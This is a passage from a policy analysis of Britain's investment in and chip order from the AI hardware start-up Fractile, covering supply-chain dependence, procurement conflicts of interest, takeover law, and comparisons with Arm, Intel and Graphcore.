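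If Fractile's chips are as good as the company hopes, they could do more than their share of the power suggests. If they used 3 megawatts and produced ten times as many tokens per unit of energy as GPUs, they would do the work of 30 megawatts of GPUs, doubling the whole machine's usefulness for some tasks. But Goodwin's "up to 10 times" refers to speed, and a faster answer doesn't necessarily take less energy.

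The size also matters less for research than it would for a commercial service. A few thousand fast chips would let many British scientists run AI agents that they could not otherwise afford, and the state would decide who used the chips. When a member of Parliament asked in June how far Britain's AI relied on computing that foreign companies own, the government pointed to the AI Research Resource (UK Parliament, 2026). That is a fair answer for public research, but not for British businesses, which will do most of their computing in private data centres.

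Narayan (2026) confirmed in *Artificial Intelligence* that ministers plan to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. Part of the extra capacity will come from a rented cloud service, so even this resource will not run entirely on state-owned machines. In a notice on Find a Tender, the government's contracts website, DSIT expected the supplier to subcontract to a range of cloud companies. The government planned to spend up to £250 million on the service, more than it has promised the three British chip firms.

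### Where a Fractile chip comes from

The state can choose who uses the new supercomputer, but not whether its suppliers can make more chips for it. Most of what goes into a Fractile system will come from other countries:

| Stage | Where it happens | What Britain depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Mainly London and Bristol | Design software, mostly from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and the German-owned Siemens EDA |
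| Making the processor | Abroad | A very small number of advanced factories, chiefly those of TSMC, Samsung and Intel |
| Making the DRAM | Abroad | Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which make most of the world's DRAM, or smaller Asian firms |
| Stacking memory on the processor | Abroad, mostly in Asia | Specialised bonding equipment and the few companies able to use it at scale |
| Building the system | Bristol | Imported circuit boards, power supplies and cooling parts |
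| Installation | The British host site | British engineers, with help from the supplier |

The engineers in Bristol will learn how to build and repair complete AI systems, but they can't do anything until the chips arrive.

An earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan could therefore stop Fractile's production as well as Nvidia's. Fractile could not quickly move production elsewhere, because engineers fit a chip's layout to one factory's process, and adapting it to another can take a year or more and cost tens of millions of pounds. When factories are short of capacity, a start-up also has less influence than a customer that buys billions of dollars' worth of chips a year. In such a crisis, British data centres might get Nvidia's chips before Fractile's.

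A memory shortage would cause a similar problem, because Fractile's memory is custom-made. Another manufacturer would have to produce a matching design to supply it, and few would do that for a small order.

British design is more useful if another country restricts finished chips. In November 2025 President Trump said that only American customers should have Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips, according to Gulf Today. If his government had enforced this against allies but left American design software and factory equipment unrestricted, Fractile could have offered British buyers an alternative made in Asia. Such a limited restriction would have been possible if the aim was to keep the best chips at home and not to punish Britain. The threat did not stop sales to allies. Firmus announced its Melbourne contract four months later, and GB300 chips are part of the Blackwell family.

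Having a British supplier also helps when a problem comes from a supplier's commercial decisions. If Nvidia stopped updating the software for an older chip, a British research centre could do little. Fractile's engineers are close by, and the AI Research Resource would be a more important customer to Fractile than to Nvidia. This advantage lasts only while Fractile stays in business. The government could protect itself by buying spare parts and requiring Fractile to deposit its software and repair instructions with an independent company, which would release them if Fractile failed.

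Machines already in Britain would keep working through most supply crises, whoever designed them. A year's supply of spare Nvidia systems would protect researchers from a blockade better than a British design that nobody could manufacture. The government's order makes more sense as a way to test whether British chips work and help their designers sell them than as insurance against a supply crisis.

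### When the shareholder is also the customer

The state owns shares in at least two of the three companies it is buying from. The Sovereign AI Fund invested in OLIX in the summer and in Fractile in November, less than a month before the award. In the hardware plan, the UK government asked the Fund to help bring new technologies into the AI Research Resource, so the link between investment and procurement is deliberate. This link is useful because the Fund learns about a company's technology, and officials who buy computers can use that knowledge to avoid bad suppliers.

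The state's shareholding gives it little direct financial reason to overpay Fractile or buy bad chips from it. The state probably owns less than 1% of the company, so if it overpaid by £1 million, its shares would gain less than £10,000. To recover the cost of a £48.9 million order through a 0.9% stake, Fractile's value would have to rise by £5.4 billion, roughly doubling.

Reputation is a stronger reason to go easy on the hardware. Ministers have publicly presented Fractile as a British success, and rejecting its chips in 2028 would embarrass them and might deter other customers. The Fund's staff would also have reason to want a lenient test, because their record depends partly on Fractile's performance. The pressure would be greatest if the chips narrowly failed, because it would then be easy to relax the benchmark or extend the deadline.

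The December announcement mentions no such investment in Lumai, so Lumai could reasonably worry about the next £250 million purchase, as could foreign bidders. If the Fund passes on what it learns as a shareholder in Fractile and OLIX, those companies might get credit for progress that Lumai had no chance to demonstrate. If the Fund's staff heard about a rival's bid, that information could also reach Fractile and OLIX.

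The Procurement Act 2023 addresses part of this problem by requiring public bodies to identify conflicts of interest among the people involved in a purchase and take reasonable steps to deal with them. If a bidder would still have an unfair advantage, the public body must exclude that bidder. These rules mainly concern individuals, such as an official who works for the Fund and also scores bids. They don't stop the state from buying from a company in which it has shares. The simplest safeguard would be to keep the Fund's staff out of the scoring and testing.

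Under subsidy law, a payment can count as a subsidy if it gives a company a benefit that it could not have got on the market. The Fund's investment should pass this test if it paid the same price as private investors. The hardware order is harder to assess, because nobody knows the market price of a chip that isn't on sale. The government would have a good defence if it paid about what the same amount of useful computing would cost on Nvidia's machines. If it paid more to help a British company get started, the extra could count as a subsidy. That would not make the payment illegal, but officials would have to show that it served a public purpose and was no larger than necessary.

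Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. Where the Act applies, public bodies normally have to set performance measures for contracts worth more than £5 million and publish those contracts within 90 days of signing, with sensitive details removed. A notice on Find a Tender for a much smaller DSIT research contract lists its performance measures and records that officials assessed conflicts of interest. But some purchases are exempt, and UKRI, the main public funder of British research, used an exemption for the new supercomputer in Edinburgh. If the government has done the same here, it could still choose to publish the benchmark, the payment terms and the share each company receives.

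The government will also need an independent tester for the chips. The Scaling Inference Lab has the right purpose, but its founder, ARIA, gave Fractile a £5 million grant in 2024. An outside laboratory could run the tests and publish the results for all three companies beside those for the Nvidia system then on sale.

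## Can the state keep Fractile British?

If Fractile's chips pass the government's tests, foreign companies will have more reason to buy the company. The state has little power as a shareholder to stop them. It probably owns less than 1% of Fractile, and neither the government nor the company has disclosed that the state has a board seat, a veto or any other special right. Ministers can legally block takeovers, but they did so only seven times in the four years to March 2026, and never against an American buyer. They have a better chance of keeping Fractile's engineers in Britain than of keeping its shares in British ownership.

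### Why the investors will want to sell

The four firms that led the November round are all American, but their business model matters more than their nationality. A venture firm raises a fund from pension schemes, universities and rich families, usually for about ten years, and has to return the money with a profit. A young chip company pays no dividends, so the venture firm has to sell its shares in the company. This sale, called an exit, usually happens when another company buys the whole business or when the business lists on a stock market.

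The November investors bought in at a valuation of $7 billion. To triple their money, a typical target, they need Fractile to be worth $21 billion, or about $26 billion if it first issues new shares amounting to a fifth of the company. Few British companies could pay that for a chip designer. Arm might, but Japan's SoftBank owns most of it. Nvidia's data-centre business, by contrast, takes in $21 billion in about 18 days. Fractile's investors will therefore look mainly to American buyers and the New York stock market, as British venture firms would in their place.

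### Four ways to leave

A foreign company could buy Fractile outright, as SoftBank bought Graphcore. Ministers could block the sale on security grounds, and competition authorities could object if the buyer were a rival. Opposition from regulators in several countries ended Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm in 2022. A buyer can avoid some of this scrutiny by licensing the technology and hiring the staff without buying the company. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder. British ministers can review a licence but not the hiring of staff. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-chip technology to a Chinese company.

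Fractile could also put itself under a new American parent company, which lawyers call a flip. Shareholders would swap their shares in the British company for shares in the American one. The engineers might notice no difference at first, but board meetings, patents and the tax on future profits could move to the United States. Under British law, an internal reorganisation can count as an acquisition even when the ultimate owners stay the same, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). Fractile would therefore probably need government approval. The government may exempt some reorganisations within a corporate group, but a carelessly worded exemption could prevent it from reviewing a flip.

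A New York listing would be harder to prevent. Fractile could sell shares there and remain a British company with a London headquarters. If no single buyer took a large holding, nobody would need the government's permission. The board and the main shareholders would decide, and ministers could do little except argue for London.

Growth abroad is the hardest to stop, because there is no transaction to review. Fractile could keep its headquarters in London and put most of its new engineers in the United States or Taiwan, where it is already hiring. It has promised to spend £100 million in Britain over three years, but DIGIT reported that Fractile is providing that money itself, so the state has no payment to withhold if the company breaks the promise. The £100 million, about $132 million, is also only 18% of the round Fractile has since raised in November. Fractile could keep its promise and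 still spend four-fifths of the new money abroad, though much of that would go to foreign factories anyway.

### What a shareholder can block

An ordinary share gives its owner a vote, part of any dividend and a copy of the annual accounts. Shareholders need 5% of the votes to demand a meeting and 25% to block the biggest decisions, and the state has far less than 5%. Investors in Fractile's two 2026 rounds own roughly 26% to 30% between them, so they could probably block such a decision if they voted together.

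Venture investors usually also negotiate extra rights. A company may need the consent of its main investors before it sells itself, issues shares or moves its parent company abroad. Investors use these vetoes to protect their profit, so they would normally block a sale only if the price was too low. Many investment contracts also contain a "drag-along" clause, which forces the remaining shareholders to sell on the same terms once a set majority accepts an offer for the company. If Fractile's contracts include one, the state could vote against a takeover and still have to sell its shares.

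A golden share is a special share, often worth almost nothing, that gives a government a veto over certain decisions. Margaret Thatcher's government kept golden shares in several companies that it privatised in the 1980s. The state still has one in Rolls-Royce and one in BAE Systems, where any single foreign shareholder is limited to 15%. The veto works only if ministers are willing to keep it and use it. In 1989 the government gave up its golden share in the carmaker Jaguar a year early, and Ford bought the company.

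The United States revived the idea in 2025, when it demanded a golden share in US Steel before letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy it. US Steel now needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or to move its legal home, production or jobs abroad. A similar share in Fractile would protect against a flip and much of the risk of growth abroad.

Fractile's shareholders would have little reason to agree to one. It would normally need 75% of their votes, and it would put off the buyers they hope to attract. If it lowered Fractile's value by only 10%, they would lose $700 million, almost as much as the company raised in November, in return for probably £25 million to £50 million of public money. The state could ask for more from a company if it supplied most of the first round.

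Sovereign AI wants Britain to have the "strategic control" to turn its AI companies into global leaders, but it also promises to invest on market terms, which normally give a very small shareholder no control. Peter Kyle, when business secretary, said the government would not "sit aside from the businesses we are backing". City A.M.'s *Peter Kyle vows state will take bigger stakes* describes this as support such as helping companies past bureaucratic barriers, which is useful but would not stop a sale.

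The Cabinet Office mentioned no special right when it announced the Fractile investment. British companies must file their constitutions on the public register, so outsiders can check whether the state has a golden share, though a veto in a private contract might not appear there.

### The power to stop a takeover

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives ministers much more power than their shares do. A buyer must notify the government before its holding in a company in a sensitive industry passes 25% or 50%, or reaches 75%. It must also do so before gaining the power to pass or block shareholder resolutions, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Confirms Changes to NSIA Mandatory Notification Sectors*. Such a deal is legally void if the buyer completes it without approval.

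One of the 17 industries the Act covers is computing hardware, which almost certainly includes Fractile's processors. The UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026) sets out ministers' decision to create a separate category for semiconductors. The new category would cover more of the design of processors and memory chips, as well as advanced packaging, so it would include almost everything Fractile does. It still needed secondary legislation in September 2026.

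Ministers can also "call in" a deal for a full review, including one for a smaller stake that gives the buyer material influence over the company. They made an order about the purchase of 12.93% of Paragraf, which makes electronics from graphene, according to the UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022). If nobody notified the government of a deal, ministers have up to five years to call it in, according to White & Case's *UK FDI*. After a review they can clear the deal, attach conditions, block it or unwind it.

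They rarely do more than clear it. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) gives these figures for the year to March 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Notifications received | 1,324 |
| Deals called in for a full review | 60 |
| Deals allowed with conditions | 8 |
| Deals blocked | 1 |

In *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, the defence think tank RUSI counted one block in the previous year, none in 2023–24 and five in 2022–23. Six of the seven buyers had links to China, and the other was an investment firm with Russian founders. In one case, ministers ordered Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, to sell Britain's largest chip factory, in Newport. They then let the American company Vishay buy it. The Act let ministers remove an owner they distrusted, but it did not make the factory British-owned.

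Ministers would probably let an American company buy Fractile, with conditions on what must stay in Britain. They did this in 2025, when the American company IonQ bought all of Oxford Ionics, a British quantum computing company. The UK Government's *Acquisition of Oxford Ionics Limited by IonQ Inc* (2025) lists two conditions. IonQ must keep current and future generations of the hardware in Britain so that the government can have it tested. It must also maintain Oxford Ionics' science and engineering in Britain, including qualified staff, assets and manufacturing capacity. Three months later ministers imposed conditions on the American-owned buyer of Oxford Nanoscience, which makes refrigerators for quantum computers. RUSI reports that the buyer must continue to manufacture in Britain and supply customers from there.

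These are strong conditions, but the published notice requires IonQ only to maintain the work in Britain. IonQ could presumably keep its current Oxford team and hire everyone else in the United States. Fractile is growing so fast that a promise to maintain 100 or 200 jobs could soon cover only a small part of the business.

Ministers also need a security reason to block a sale, since the Act does not let them do so to protect profits or jobs. The December hardware order may help provide one. If public researchers depended on Fractile's machines, ministers could argue that a sale put assured British access to important technology at risk, which RUSI lists as a recurring concern in these cases. But an American buyer could meet that concern by promising to keep supplying and repairing the machines, so it is a better argument for imposing conditions on a sale than for blocking it.

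The Burnham government cares more openly about sovereignty than its predecessors, and RUSI finds it hard to predict which technologies the government will consider too important to leave uncontrolled. But blocking a sale of Fractile would anger the United States. Investors in the next British chip company would also learn that they might not be able to sell it to the highest bidder, so they would pay less for its shares or ask it to move to Delaware before they invested.

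### Arm and SoftBank's promises

The sale of Arm shows how much a government can get from promises made at a takeover. SoftBank offered £24.3 billion for the Cambridge chip designer in July 2016, which was 43% above the latest share price, according to Arm (2016). About 95% of shareholders' votes were in favour. ITPro's *ARM shareholders approve SoftBank takeover* reported that the former minister Paul Myners called the deal an example of Britain "selling out of our winners". Theresa May's government supported it.

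SoftBank promised that within five years it would at least double Arm's British workforce and increase its workforce elsewhere, and that it would keep the headquarters in Cambridge for that period. City A.M.'s *How SoftBank won “national interest” backing from Theresa May* put the British target at 3,498 people. SoftBank also agreed to keep the proportion of technical staff at 76.7%, so it could not meet the target mainly by hiring cheaper non-technical workers.

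These promises were legally binding, which was new. The American food company Kraft had promised to keep a Cadbury factory open when it bid for the company, then closed it, and in 2014 the drug company Pfizer made vague commitments during a failed bid for AstraZeneca. The Takeover Panel, which regulates bids for British public companies, responded by creating the "post-offer undertaking" (Fortune, 2016). Bidders don't have to give one, but any they give is binding. SoftBank's undertakings on Arm were the first, and Conventus Law (2016) noted that SoftBank attached no conditions that would have released it from them if business went badly.

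The promises worked while they lasted. Arm stayed in Cambridge and had about 3,500 British staff by early 2022, in line with the target. ITPro's *ARM hires 1,000 staff after SoftBank buy-out* reports that some of the early increase came from employees whom SoftBank transferred to Arm, which the rules allowed. The increase in headcount therefore slightly overstates the number of new jobs.

The undertakings expired in September 2021. Six months later, after Nvidia's attempt to buy it had collapsed, Arm announced plans to cut 12% to 15% of its workforce, mostly in Britain and the United States. It might have made fewer of those cuts in Britain if the undertakings had still applied. In September 2023 SoftBank listed Arm in New York, although successive British governments had lobbied for London. The undertakings had never covered where Arm listed its shares. Arm kept its headquarters in Cambridge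 even after they expired.

SoftBank paid the equivalent of about $32 billion for Arm in 2016, and City A.M. valued the company at around $370 billion in 2026. The British investors who sold missed that gain, and no promise about jobs could have made up for it. The government got the five years of work in Britain that it had asked for.

The state could not use post-offer undertakings at Fractile, because they belong to the rules for companies with publicly traded shares and Fractile is private. Ministers would have to write any promises into a security order instead. Such an order can last longer than five years, because it stays in force until ministers change or revoke it. But a future government might be more willing to release the buyer from its promises. Ministers varied three orders and revoked two in 2025–26, according to Clifford Chance.

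### What the United States got from Intel

In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, more than 130 times the likely upper end of Britain's investment in Fractile. The US government received up to 433.3 million shares at an average of $20.47 each, about 17% below the closing price of $24.80 on the day of the deal (Tom's Hardware, *Trump says U.S. govt will take a 10 percent ownership stake*, 2025). Britain, by contrast, says it invests on the same terms as private investors.

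The United States bought its Intel shares with money the company had expected to receive without giving up shares. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), $5.7 billion came from grants that the government had already agreed to give the company, and $3.2 billion from a separate programme to make secure chips.

Even with 10% of Intel, the US government has few of a shareholder's usual rights. It has no board seat and no right to inside information. It must vote as Intel's board recommends, except on a few matters, such as a proposal that would seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government.

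The most useful part of the deal for Britain to copy is a warrant, which is a right to buy more shares at a fixed price. If Intel's stake in its foundry, the part of the business that makes chips for other companies, falls below 51% within five years, the US government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, valued the government's existing shares at about $24 billion in early November 2026, or $55 each. Intel may still sell the foundry, but at that share price, using the warrant would earn the government a profit of about $8.5 billion at the expense of Intel's other shareholders.

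Britain could ask a young company for something similar. Suppose Fractile had given the state a warrant to buy 5% of its shares at the November price, usable only if the company moved its headquarters and chip design abroad. If a buyer then paid $30 billion for Fractile and moved both, the state would gain about $1.15 billion. The warrant would cost the other shareholders nothing as long as Fractile stayed, so they might accept it more readily than a golden share. A very rich buyer might still move the company, but taxpayers would get some compensation.

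The United States had far more bargaining power over Intel than Britain has over Fractile. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) cites a *WIRED* report that court documents show the Commerce Department did not treat the Intel deal as a negotiation. A judge was due to hear the case on 10 December 2026. Britain could not put the same pressure on Fractile without frightening away the founders it wants to attract.

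A large public stake also has drawbacks for the company. Intel made 76% of its 2024 sales outside the United States and warned that having the government as a major shareholder could bring new restrictions in other countries and deter potential partners. Fractile also hopes to sell abroad, so it may prefer a very small government stake. Public stakes also change value quickly. Phillips calculated that the US government's Intel shares were worth about $61 billion in June 2026, two and a half times their value in November.

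### Has policy changed since Graphcore?

Fractile looks much stronger than Graphcore did when it was sold, but only some of the difference comes from the British government.

| | Graphcore | Fractile |
|---|---|---|
| Private capital raised | $600m–$700m before its sale | About $980m by November 2026 |
| Highest valuation | $2.8bn, in 2020 | $7bn, in November 2026 |
| Product at that valuation | Chips on sale | No production chip; first due in 2027 |
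| Customers | Microsoft, which withdrew; 2022 revenue of $2.7m | Preliminary $250m order from Anthropic reported; no disclosed revenue |
| Public shareholding | None reported | Two public investors, probably under 1% in total |
| Public orders | No machine in the AI Research Resource | Part of £146.8m in contracts |
| Market | Fell out of favour in 2022, just before ChatGPT | Heavy demand for inference chips |

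Both the shareholding and the order result from government policy. In 2023 Graphcore asked for a share of the government's computing budget and was refused, while Fractile received an order before it had a chip to sell. The order is the more important change because Graphcore needed customers more than shareholders.

Fractile's capital and valuation come mainly from the AI boom. Private investors had driven up the price before the government bought any shares. If Fractile receives a third of the hardware order, the order and the share purchase will together provide roughly £75 million to £100 million in public support, compared with about £740 million from private investors. Anthropic's interest reflects both its engineers' opinion of the design and the AI boom.

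Nexithon Technologies' *Fractile's $720M Series C and the UK bid for AI inference silicon* (2026) describes the public investment as an option on British AI hardware. The comparison is fair in that the state has paid a small sum for a chance to benefit if the chips work. But an option normally lets its owner buy later at a price fixed in advance, and the state would have to buy any further Fractile shares at whatever they cost then.

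Policy would matter more in a downturn. If Fractile lost money at Graphcore's 2022 rate, about $205 million a year, the money from the November round would last three and a half years, until spring 2030. Mass production would use it up faster. If private investors had lost interest in AI chips by then, a public order or a large investment by the British Business Bank could decide whether Fractile stayed independent or sold itself cheaply, as Graphcore did.

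### Does it matter who owns the company?

Most of what Britain gains from a chip company comes from the work done in Britain. In the earlier example of a British company with $50 billion in sales and a 50% margin, British shareholders' profit made up $2.25 billion of the $13 billion a year that stayed in Britain. If foreigners owned every share but changed nothing else, Britain would still keep 83% of that $13 billion.

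Several companies have kept operating in Britain under foreign owners. Google's DeepMind is still in London 12 years after its sale. IonQ said it would make Oxford its global centre for engineering and research, DataCentreNews UK reported, though a buyer has a strong incentive to say this while seeking approval. Foreign owners can also be more patient than British ones. SoftBank has paid for far more engineers at Graphcore than the company could afford alone.

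The example also shows why control matters. If the foreign owner moved abroad half of the $7 billion of research, sales and administration done in Britain, the country would lose $3.5 billion a year, more than all the profit that British shareholders had received. The owner could do this without closing a laboratory, by putting the next one somewhere else, as SoftBank is doing with Graphcore's campus in Bengaluru. A closure would make the news and might break a promise to ministers, but few people would notice if the British office stayed the same size while the company tripled elsewhere.

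The location of senior jobs matters too. People who run a growing chip company learn to sell chips, negotiate with factories and manage thousands of engineers, and some later start their own companies. If those jobs move to California, Britain may keep excellent designers but have few people who know how to build another company like Fractile.

British ownership would not guarantee any of this. EMEA Finance notes that many British founders leave for the United States once their companies reach a certain size, and Fractile is already expanding abroad under its British founder. Foreign buyers also do not always get a bargain. The Tony Blair Institute's *Transparency, Accountability, Predictability* links a rise of almost 400% in foreign takeovers between 2015 and 2022 to low British share prices, but $7 billion is not a low price for a company without a product.

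The US government can give orders to American companies, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. Fractile is already exposed to American law because it relies on American design software. If an American company bought it, however, the US government could tell its managers directly whom to supply and which designs to share, even if the engineers stayed in Bristol. Ministers who care mainly about jobs could accept that risk in exchange for firm conditions on the sale. If they care more about having a supplier that no foreign government can instruct, they would need to keep the parent company British, and their present shareholding gives them no way to do so.
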